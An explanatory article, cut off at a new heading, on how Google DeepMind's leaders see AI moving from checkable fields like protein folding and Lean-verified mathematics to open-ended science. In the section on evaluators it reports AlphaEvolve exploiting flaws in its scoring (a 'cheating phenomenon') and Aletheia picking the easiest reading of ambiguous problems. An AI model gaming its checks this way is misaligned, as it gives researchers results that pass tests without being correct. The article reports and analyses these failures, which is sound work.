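# How Google DeepMind's leaders view AI moving from verifiable domains to open-ended science

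## Why do DeepMind's leaders treat AlphaFold as the model for AI in science?

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's leading AI laboratory, made its name with systems that play board games, prove mathematical statements, write programs and predict the shapes of proteins. In each of these fields, a machine can check an answer against the rules of the game, the rules of logic, a set of tests or a measured structure. The lab's leaders expect AI to transform the rest of science too, including the large part where answers can't be checked this way. When they argue for this, they usually cite AlphaFold, the protein system.

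A verifiable domain is a field in which people or machines can check a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and reliably. The procedure they use to check it is called the evaluator. Evaluators matter because of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned a higher score. For example, when a system is learning to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, the evaluator can run each attempt on a hundred lists and count how many come out in order. If one attempt gets 40 right and another gets 70, the training algorithm makes programs like the second more likely. This repeats thousands of times without anybody reading the programs. The result can only be as good as the evaluator. If all the test lists are short, a program that fails on long lists can still get a perfect score.

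In open-ended science nobody supplies the question, the hypothesis or the standard of success in advance. A biologist who wants to know why tissue ages has to decide what to measure and what would count as an explanation, and one experiment may take months. At Davos on 20 January 2026, a moderator asked Hassabis whether he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Hassabis said he did, according to a transcript published by the newsletter A Letter a Day. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because their output is verifiable, while some areas of natural science are "much harder", where a chemist may not know whether a new compound is right, or a physicist whether a prediction is. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, was on stage with him and expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026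 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*.

The leaders are Demis Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Pushmeet Kohli, the last three authors listed on the 2021 AlphaFold paper. Hassabis co-founded the lab and was its chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change formalised his move from daily management towards scientific applications and the strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the lab as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. Kohli heads the science programme and, in early 2026, was vice president of science and strategic initiatives. John Jumper,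 the AlphaFold paper's first author, has since left for Anthropic.

### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory years. AlphaFold uses the sequence to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

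AlphaFold receives the protein's sequence along with the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, lined up so that matching positions share a column. *Starting at Go* explains that two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, even when they sit far apart along the chain. Two columns that vary together therefore suggest that the two positions are close in space, a clue biologists had been using for some time.

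*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two main stages. The first keeps two tables, one holding the aligned sequences and the other holding the network's current estimate of how each pair of positions in the chain is related. Each table repeatedly updates the other. The pair table must also be geometrically consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the pairs that form a triangle with it. The second stage converts the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The network then feeds its output back in as input several times to refine the structure. Along with the coordinates, it gives a confidence estimate for each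 position.

Jumper and his team trained AlphaFold by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The network sees problems together with their answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce the distance between its predictions and the true positions. The answers came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Hassabis usually puts the number of structures at about 150,000, the lab's 2020 announcement gave about 170,000, and the paper gives around 100,000 distinct proteins. To get more training data, the team had a trained network predict structures for roughly 350,000 further sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on both the measured and predicted structures.

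DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a contest it did not control. Since 1994, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has asked teams every two years to predict protein structures that laboratories have just measured or are still measuring, and have not published, so nobody can look up the answers or tune a method to them. An early AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was still too inaccurate to be of scientific use. In 2020 the rebuilt version reached a median of 92.4 on CASP's main scale, and 87.0 on the hardest targets, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The scale runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed within a set distance of their correct position. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regards about 90 as competitive with experiment. For the protein's backbone, Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms, against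 2.8 for the next best method; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the assessment team, called the result astonishing.

In July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database from nearly one million predicted structures to over 200 million, covering almost every protein then catalogued (Stroe, 2022, *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science*). The archive of 170,000 measured structures could cover fewer than one in a thousand of these predictions. For the rest, biologists rely on AlphaFold's own confidence estimates, which track its real accuracy well but imperfectly (a correlation of 0.76 in the 2021 paper). So even in this model case, AlphaFold was checked against measured structures in training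 and in the contest, and users accepted most of its later predictions on the strength of those results.

### From a prize to a method

Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024).

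Hassabis used his Nobel lecture of 8 December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, to make a broader case for AI in science. His slides begin with Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They then turn to proteins and compare the search for the best Go move with the search for the best molecule in chemical space. The slides describe AlphaFold as a "proof point" for a coming era of digital biology. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) used the phrase again a year later in *AlphaFold*, calling the system the lab's "first major proof point" that AI can advance science.

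AlphaFold is meant to prove that a recipe works and can be reused on other problems. In the lecture and in an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for today's AI. The answer must lie somewhere in a space of combinations too large to check one by one. There must be enough data to learn the structure of that space, or a simulator that can generate the data, and ideally both. There must also be a clear objective, such as a quantity to maximize or minimize. A system can then learn which regions are plausible and search only there. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later search needs little.

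Go fits perfectly. It has about 10^170 possible positions, a program can simulate any number of games by playing itself, and the objective is to win. Protein structure fits nearly as well. A typical chain could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, the Protein Data Bank supplied the examples, and the target was the measured shape. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), Kohli says the problem had "all the right ingredients".

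The parallel with Go is looser than the slides suggest. Hassabis gives minimising free energy as an example of an objective that a natural system provides, and a folding protein does seem to settle into a low-energy state. But AlphaFold's network predicts coordinates directly instead of searching for that state. The only step that uses a physical energy function is a final clean-up, which Jumper and colleagues found did not make the predictions more accurate. The network was instead trained to match measured structures, which other people had spent decades producing. Kohli writes that a single structure can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the typical cost were even $100,000, the archive of these structures would represent about $17 billion of laboratory work.

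Besides suitability for AI, the lab's leaders look for what they call "root node" problems. Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving certain problems opens whole new branches of research, and he names fusion, weather, materials and fundamental mathematics alongside proteins. Kohli also looks for bottlenecks that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within ten years. Weather is both important and suitable for AI, because forecasts matter to almost everyone, the records go back decades, and each forecast can be checked within days.

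Physicists infer unseen dark matter from the way galaxies move, but they don't know what it is. A computer could search a list of hypothetical particles, but the answer may not be on the list, since a minority of physicists suspect that the law of gravity needs changing instead. Telescopes provide plenty of data but no solved examples, of which AlphaFold had more than 100,000. Cosmologists can simulate a universe full of a given kind of dark matter only after someone specifies the kind. The obvious objective is to fit the observations, but accounts that differ completely about what dark matter is can fit them about equally well, so searching for the best fit wouldn't reliably identify the true one.

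This matters for Hassabis's programme because the questions that drew him to science don't meet his own conditions either. When Manyika asked him for the most important unsolved problems, he named the nature of time, the nature of gravity and how both fit with quantum physics. He thinks AI could still help by processing data or assisting with new conjectures, but he expects human experts to supply the conjectures for the next decade or so.

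### Is AlphaFold a fair example?

An obvious objection is that AlphaFold was a lucky case. Few fields have a public archive of solved problems that dozens of laboratories filled over decades to a common standard, and fewer also have a blind contest. Today's methods make the shortage worse because they need so many examples. Forty good ones may be enough for a graduate student but far too few for a neural network. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis conceded that the human brain is "far more sample-efficient" and does not need the entire internet to learn, according to *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

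Another complaint is that AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it in milliseconds, or why physics favours that shape over others. In 2021, Jumper and colleagues claimed only "the structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to turn from pure physics to statistical work-arounds by around 2010, because it was becoming clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy with the computers available. AlphaFold succeeded with the statistical approach. The missing explanation doesn't matter to a biologist who needs only the shape of an enzyme, but it makes AlphaFold a weaker precedent for questions where the goal is an explanation, such as those about dark matter.

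The leaders concede much of this. Hassabis says that AlphaFold 2 gave a "static snapshot" of molecules that keep moving and changing shape. Kohli lists protein dynamics and function as open problems, and says that science has always aimed to understand as well as to predict. At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, Hassabis called protein structure an important but "small component" of drug discovery. A compound's toxicity and how the body absorbs it are in some ways more complicated, he said, and Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded to build on AlphaFold, has to predict those too.

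He replies that people used to say the same about proteins. In the transcript of the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he says he believes the harder problems will be solved, and that he believes this "because of AlphaFold", which experts had thought almost impossible. He hopes to cut the average time to develop a new drug from ten years to months, perhaps weeks. AlphaFold is good evidence that expert pessimism can be badly wrong about a problem that meets the three conditions, but it is weak evidence about a problem that lacks one of them. Data on how compounds behave in human bodies, for example, are much harder to obtain than crystal structures.

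Hassabis's better answer for fields that are short of data is to build a simulator. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins pair up with DNA, RNA and other molecules. He would next model a whole chain of reactions, then a simple cell such as yeast, and finally a virtual cell in which biologists explore by computer and use the laboratory only to test the results. That would make a large part of biology more verifiable. But somebody must first check the simulator against real cells, and he admits that modelling a cell, where many molecules interact in cascades at once, will need much better methods than predicting pairs.

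This optimism rests on a conjecture he put on a slide in Stockholm, that a non-quantum learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that most things in nature, from a cell's behaviour to a planet's orbit, have a stable structure that has survived over time, and that such structure ought to be learnable. If he is right, AlphaFold's success was not a fluke. But a pattern can be learnable in principle even when nobody has the examples to learn it from.

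### From single-purpose models to agents

AlphaFold does one job, and for years the lab entered new sciences by building other single-purpose systems, including ones for weather, fusion plasma and genetic mutations. By early 2026 Kohli was describing a shift towards agents, which are language models that receive a goal and some tools, then plan and carry out many steps by themselves. His example is Google's Co-Scientist, launched in 2025, which draws on existing literature to propose hypotheses for laboratories to test. He groups AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with automatic evaluators, with AlphaFold rather than with the agents. In New Delhi Hassabis looked forward to the two traditions merging, with general models such as Google's Gemini adopting the planning techniques of the game-playing systems.

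The shift became clear in May 2026 with Gemini for Science, which uses general agents in place of specialised models. That month, after Google's developer conference, Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that agents are a "practice run" for AGI, which he said could be four years away or less.

Scientists can give an agent a problem that has no archive of data and no contest, because they can describe it in words. The description then has to define the problem, as the measured structures did for AlphaFold. Kohli reports that unless scientists state the problem with extreme precision, agents already tend to return solutions that break an assumption the scientists hadn't thought to write down.

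## How do AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve depend on their evaluators?

AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs, don't need an archive of solved problems because they generate their own attempts and a separate program checks or scores each one. Most attempts fail, but that does little harm because nobody has to read the failures.

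### AlphaProof and Lean

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a prover can call the numbers 2m and 2n and add them to get 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Lean accepts this proof, but it would reject a step claiming that the sum is 2mn. When a language model writes in ordinary English, it can make the same mistake in the middle of a page of correct algebra, and a person has to find it.

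Mathematicians had written too few Lean proofs to train a strong model on. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The translations were statements without proofs, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess, shogi and Go. The system searches through possible proof steps, and Lean checks them. Each time AlphaProof finds a valid proof, training adjusts the language model to favour the steps that worked, which helps AlphaProof solve harder problems.

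AlphaProof tries to both prove and disprove each statement, so it can learn even from a bad translation. If Gemini drops a condition and turns a true theorem into a false statement, a disproof of that statement is still correct mathematics.

When a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof generates variations of it and trains on those. If the original concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variation might concern only the primes. Each variation it proves adjusts the model slightly, and it continues until it can prove the original. AlphaProof therefore learns from Lean's proof checks both during the weeks of training beforehand and while it works on a single problem.

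Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

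People translated the Olympiad problems into formal mathematical language. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the problem-setter intended. A careless translation could have given AlphaProof an easier theorem, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it. The team published its full method in *Nature* on 12 November 2025. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the team acknowledged limitations on difficult problems of other kinds.

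By then the lab had already done better without Lean. On 21 July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the model's result at that year's Olympiad. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to the technology site Maginative, it solved five of the six problems for 35 points, working in natural language and within the contestants' time limit. A formal checker was evidently not essential for solving Olympiad problems, but without one, people had to read the proofs to know whether they were right.

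### How AlphaEvolve works

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that gives any version of the program a score. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with some other good ones, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
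2. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program and its score go into the database, and the better programs become the starting points for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve's language models don't learn during the search, unlike AlphaProof's. Improvements accumulate only in the database, which keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The team used two models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

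Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without making any triangles or four-sided loops. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the whole network, which helps because the best networks are often regular enough for a short program to describe. It can also evolve a program that searches for networks, so a single slow call to a language model may produce a search that tries millions of candidates by itself.

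The idea came from FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also paired a language model with an evaluator. FunSearch could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of proposals, and relied on a researcher to write a template for the rest. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and typically needs only thousands of proposals, so each evaluation can take hours.

### One multiplication fewer

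AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products, so the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

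Strassen's trick is to add numbers before multiplying them. If the matrices are A and B, one of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂). This product contains terms that don't belong in the answer, but they cancel when the seven products are added and subtracted in the right combinations. The extra additions are worth it because the method also works when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take much less computation to add than to multiply.

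A method of this kind for 4×4 matrices is a list of coefficients. Each multiplication has 48 of them: 16 for combining the entries of A, 16 for combining the entries of B, and 16 for adding the product to the entries of the answer. A method with 48 multiplications has 48 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients. To check it, a computer multiplies everything out and compares the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. This involves 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer. Finding coefficients that satisfy all the equations is very hard, but a computer can check a proposed set in a fraction of a second.

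AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that guesses the coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each changed version from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so only exactly correct methods counted. Over 15 successive changes, the models added features such as a penalty that pulled the coefficients towards round values and random noise to help the program explore.

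The resulting program found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, and therefore for ordinary ones too. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but they couldn't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, or they worked only in a special arithmetic with two numbers. Repeating the method makes the saving worthwhile. For matrices 1,024 numbers wide, five rounds take about 255 million multiplications, about 10% fewer than the 282 million for Strassen's.

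A bad proposal in this search wastes one run of the evaluator. Gemini may suggest a change based on confused reasoning, or on none that a mathematician would recognise, but this does not affect whether the final 4,096 equations hold.

### What else it found

The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, later extended the list to 67 problems. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

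Other researchers can use the same approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests that much of AlphaEvolve's success came from combining a competent model with a good evaluator, rather than from anything unique to Gemini.

Google also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can leave its remaining processors idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula for ranking the machines, using a simulator that replayed past workloads as the evaluator. The simulator was a proxy evaluator, since it measured a stand-in for Google's actual goal of reducing waste in its real data centres. So the engineers tested the winning formula on recent workloads that hadn't been used in the search, put it into use, and measured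 again. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers knew the simulator was a good stand-in only because they could check it against the real machines.

### Are evaluators enough?

Kohli, then a vice president of research at the lab, explained the approach in July 2025 in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He said that hallucinations, which people usually treat as a defect in language models, "were great" in FunSearch because some of them were insights nobody had had before. The evaluator separated those from the nonsense. As a general rule, he said, AlphaEvolve can be used wherever there is an evaluator people really trust.

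The matrix result supports him. But his argument makes reliability depend entirely on the evaluator rather than the model, and many fields have no evaluator good enough for that. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. Kohli accepted in the same interview that when a computer model describes reality imperfectly, people have to test the results in the real world.

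Even in mathematics, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon." One cause was that some conditions have to hold everywhere, but the evaluators could test them only at selected points. Suppose a function must never drop below zero, and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points. A function that is positive at all of those points but negative between them will pass, and it may score better than any valid answer. A program that exploits the flaw gets a high score, so the system keeps it and builds on it. The researchers had a similar problem when they used cheap language models as part of the scoring.

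One remedy is to use a quick check during the search and a stricter one at the end. AlphaEvolve found a 32% faster version of a piece of code that language models run constantly. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. This could have missed an error on some rare input, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

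An evaluator can also be accurate and still give the search too little guidance. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would be a correct score, but two cylinders that almost touch would earn no more than two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which rewards changes that bring them closer to touching.

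Advice from people made a large difference too. On a problem about finding the smallest set of points with a certain property, AlphaEvolve at first found only mediocre sets. The researchers then told it that a much smaller set was possible, without saying how to find one. Using the same evaluator, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known result.

It's unclear how much work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Part of the difference may be that Georgiev and colleagues took their problems from the mathematical literature, where someone had already defined exactly what counts as an answer.

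### From a good score to a proof

A high score may also cover only some of the cases that matter. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in finite grids whose width is a prime number. They wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes. The evaluator could test each construction on many large primes, but passing any number of these tests doesn't prove the general claim.

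They combined three of the lab's systems for this. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Deep Think wrote a proof that it works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the authors had to check it by hand. At the time, AlphaProof could translate only fairly simple proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's library.

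That restriction soon loosened. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (March 2026) describes how Deep Think wrote the proof of a result in mathematical physics, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped turn the proof into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean checked the final version, so neither model had to be reliable.

### Aletheia checks proofs in ordinary language

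Aletheia, an agent the lab presented in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), writes its proofs in ordinary language, as most mathematicians do. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu are among the paper's co-authors. One part of the agent writes a solution, a second looks for mistakes, and a third revises. They continue until the second part approves the solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. All three parts are built on Gemini, so the evaluator is itself a language model.

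This can work if a model is better at judging proofs than at writing them. Kohli suggested in July 2025 that Gemini was better at judging scientific ideas than at producing them. The Aletheia team found that the model identified errors it had missed while writing a solution when it checked the solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

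The first large test went badly. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 solutions that had passed its own check, and human experts could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Experts' verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
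| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

The 50 solutions in the middle row resemble the cheating in AlphaEvolve. When the wording was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading to answer. Lean might not have caught this, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. Several of the 13 good answers were also already in the literature.

Aletheia did much better two months later on First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the questions in *First Proof* on 5 February 2026, and the solutions followed on 13 February. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten without human help and gave no answer to the other four. The team considers this restraint a strength, since many mathematicians would rather have fewer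 answers they can trust.

The organisers didn't grade this first round, so the score comes from experts whom the Aletheia team consulted, some of them partly affiliated with Google. The team also used its own expertise to pick the better answers from two versions of Aletheia, and the score combines those answers. Each version answered the same six questions, and the experts accepted nine of the 12 answers. Aletheia's own check had passed all 12, so people still had to read every answer.

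The experts were unanimous about five of the six chosen solutions. On Problem 8, five of seven accepted the proof. None of them found an error, but they disagreed about whether some sketchy steps were detailed enough for a journal to publish the proof after minor revisions. Lean would have settled this by rejecting a proof with missing steps.

One of the rejected answers, to Problem 7, contained a real mistake. It relied on a rule that holds only under a condition the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later described this error as highly concealed and tested whether an AI checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could find it. Before the test, the researchers had to remove a second argument that might distract the checker and state an assumption that specialists take for granted.

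## Why does Hassabis say that AI cannot yet ask the right questions?

People chose the problems that AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and Aletheia worked on. Hassabis thinks choosing a problem is harder than solving it. In January 2025, when he was still the lab's chief executive, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that today's systems were "pretty far away" from inventing their own hypotheses or conjectures. A conjecture is an unproved statement that someone proposes as true and thinks worth investigating. He also complained that the systems were very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. He was still making both points in October 2026.

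### What makes a question good

Hassabis gave his fullest account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said that all professional scientists are technically good, but the great ones also have taste, a sense of which question or experiment is the right one. He said a good conjecture should split the hypothesis space in two, so that scientists learn a lot whether it turns out true or false.

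Suppose eight explanations of a disease are equally plausible. An experiment that splits them into two groups of four will rule out four whatever the result, and three experiments of this kind are enough to find the answer. An experiment that tests one explanation against the other seven will usually rule out only one. Choosing the better experiment is easy with a list of all eight explanations, but as with dark matter, a complete list may not exist.

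An evaluator doesn't help much with finding the right questions. Lean can verify both 3,481 × 7 = 24,367 and a deep theorem about prime numbers, but neither check shows whether the statement was worth making. Hassabis's standard is whether a mathematician like Terence Tao would call a conjecture a really deep question. He doubts that a naive search on top of a model could produce such a conjecture, and he admits that nobody quite knows what mechanism would.

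Hassabis gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example in the interview with Manyika in early 2026. He said that solving a difficult problem is useful and impressive, but that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as Riemann's is much harder.

### Jagged ability

Hassabis also complains that AI models are inconsistent. He says a model can solve Olympiad problems and then fail at elementary mathematics when someone words the question slightly differently. A human mathematician wouldn't do that. He also said that language models couldn't play chess even at an amateur level. He calls this pattern "jagged intelligence".

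A system could have either fault without the other. A pocket calculator is consistent but cannot pose a question. Srinivasa Ramanujan, one of Hassabis's heroes, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy extraordinary formulas but also some false claims about primes. Hassabis therefore wants a separate test for each fault. To test consistency, he would give a system tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then let a few hundred of the world's top experts spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw. To test creativity, he would wait for the system to make a few unmistakable discoveries.

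Jaggedness does little harm in a verifiable domain, because the evaluator discards the failures and the search continues. It is a bigger problem when a scientist has to take the answer on trust, because a model's success on a hard problem is weaker evidence than a person's that the easy steps are right.

### From a new move to a new game

Hassabis often uses Go to measure creativity. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that human experts would almost never have considered, and it helped win the game. In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said AlphaGo had found strategies that players had missed for more than 2,000 years (McDowell, 2026). He had been waiting for this kind of novelty before turning to science, but he said there were further levels of creativity. The one he keeps returning to is inventing a game as deep and elegant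 as Go.

AlphaGo could learn which moves were good because every game of Go ends with a winner. There is no comparable test of whether a newly invented game is good. A designer could ask for a game with short rules and matches that last an afternoon, in which the better player usually wins, but a search might meet all three conditions with a game that people wouldn't want to play again. Hassabis said in July 2025 that current systems wouldn't know how to narrow such a vague request to something tractable.

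He made the same point about AI research. AlphaEvolve is good at improving something specific in small steps, but he wasn't sure a system like it could have invented the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's language models are built on.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis's best-known test of scientific creativity is to train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery. He has varied the cut-off date and the discovery. In July 2025 he suggested stopping the data at 1900 and asking for both special and general relativity. With Manyika he stopped it at 1910, asked whether the system could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and said that for now the answer was "clearly no". Reports of his October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* interview disagree on both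 details. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* gives 1911 and general relativity, while InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) gives 1901 and the papers Einstein published in 1905.

The data cut-off date determines whether the test measures a system's ability to have a great idea or only its ability to develop one. General relativity grew from the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907. It says that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether the floor presses on their feet because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating upwards. A system with data up to 1910 could read this idea and would then have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein eight years but is a different kind of task. A system with data up to 1901 would need to have the idea itself, after first inventing special relativity.

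An examiner can also give the system too much help. Asking it to reconcile gravity with special relativity supplies the question, which Hassabis says is the hardest part. If the system proposes a thousand theories and a modern physicist picks the one that matches Einstein's, the physicist has supplied the taste needed to choose. A fair test would have to give the system a library and a very general instruction, and make it commit to a few ideas before anyone compared them with the textbooks.

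Later knowledge could leak into the library too. A scanned book from 1895 may have a preface from 1950, and a catalogue entry may describe an obscure paper as a forerunner of relativity. Researchers would also introduce later knowledge if they cleaned the old texts with a modern language model or adjusted the training until the results looked promising.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. A system might fail for lack of data, because today's models need enormous amounts of text and far less survives from before 1911 than exists on the modern internet. Nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed too. Hassabis accepts such a high standard because his definition of AGI covers what Einstein's brain could do.

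### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind but not one of its leaders, developed the intuition behind the Einstein test into an argument in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026). He goes further than Hassabis by saying that language models are "structurally incapable" of this kind of discovery.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows that rain wets the street, and that it rained last night, can deduce that the street got wet. Someone who has seen wet streets after fifty showers can infer by induction that rain wets streets. Abduction proposes an explanation for something observed, so someone who sees a wet street might suppose that it rained. That explanation is familiar, but in science abduction may require inventing one that nobody has thought of. Einstein described discovery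 as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. Zahavy thinks generative AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for the jump.

Hassabis uses general relativity to argue against the theory that creativity is a form of data compression. On that theory, a scientist looks for the shortest rule that accounts for the observations. But Newton's law already accounted for almost everything astronomers could measure. Mercury's orbit drifted by an unexplained 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. A small correction to Newton's law could have explained this drift, so the data gave little reason to replace gravity with curved spacetime.

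Zahavy thinks Einstein developed general relativity by imagining physical situations, such as a falling lift, and turning them into formal axioms. Language models are trained on text about falling but have no experience of it. He proposes giving them world models, which simulate a physical environment consistently enough for a system to act in it and observe the results.

### Do models need a body?

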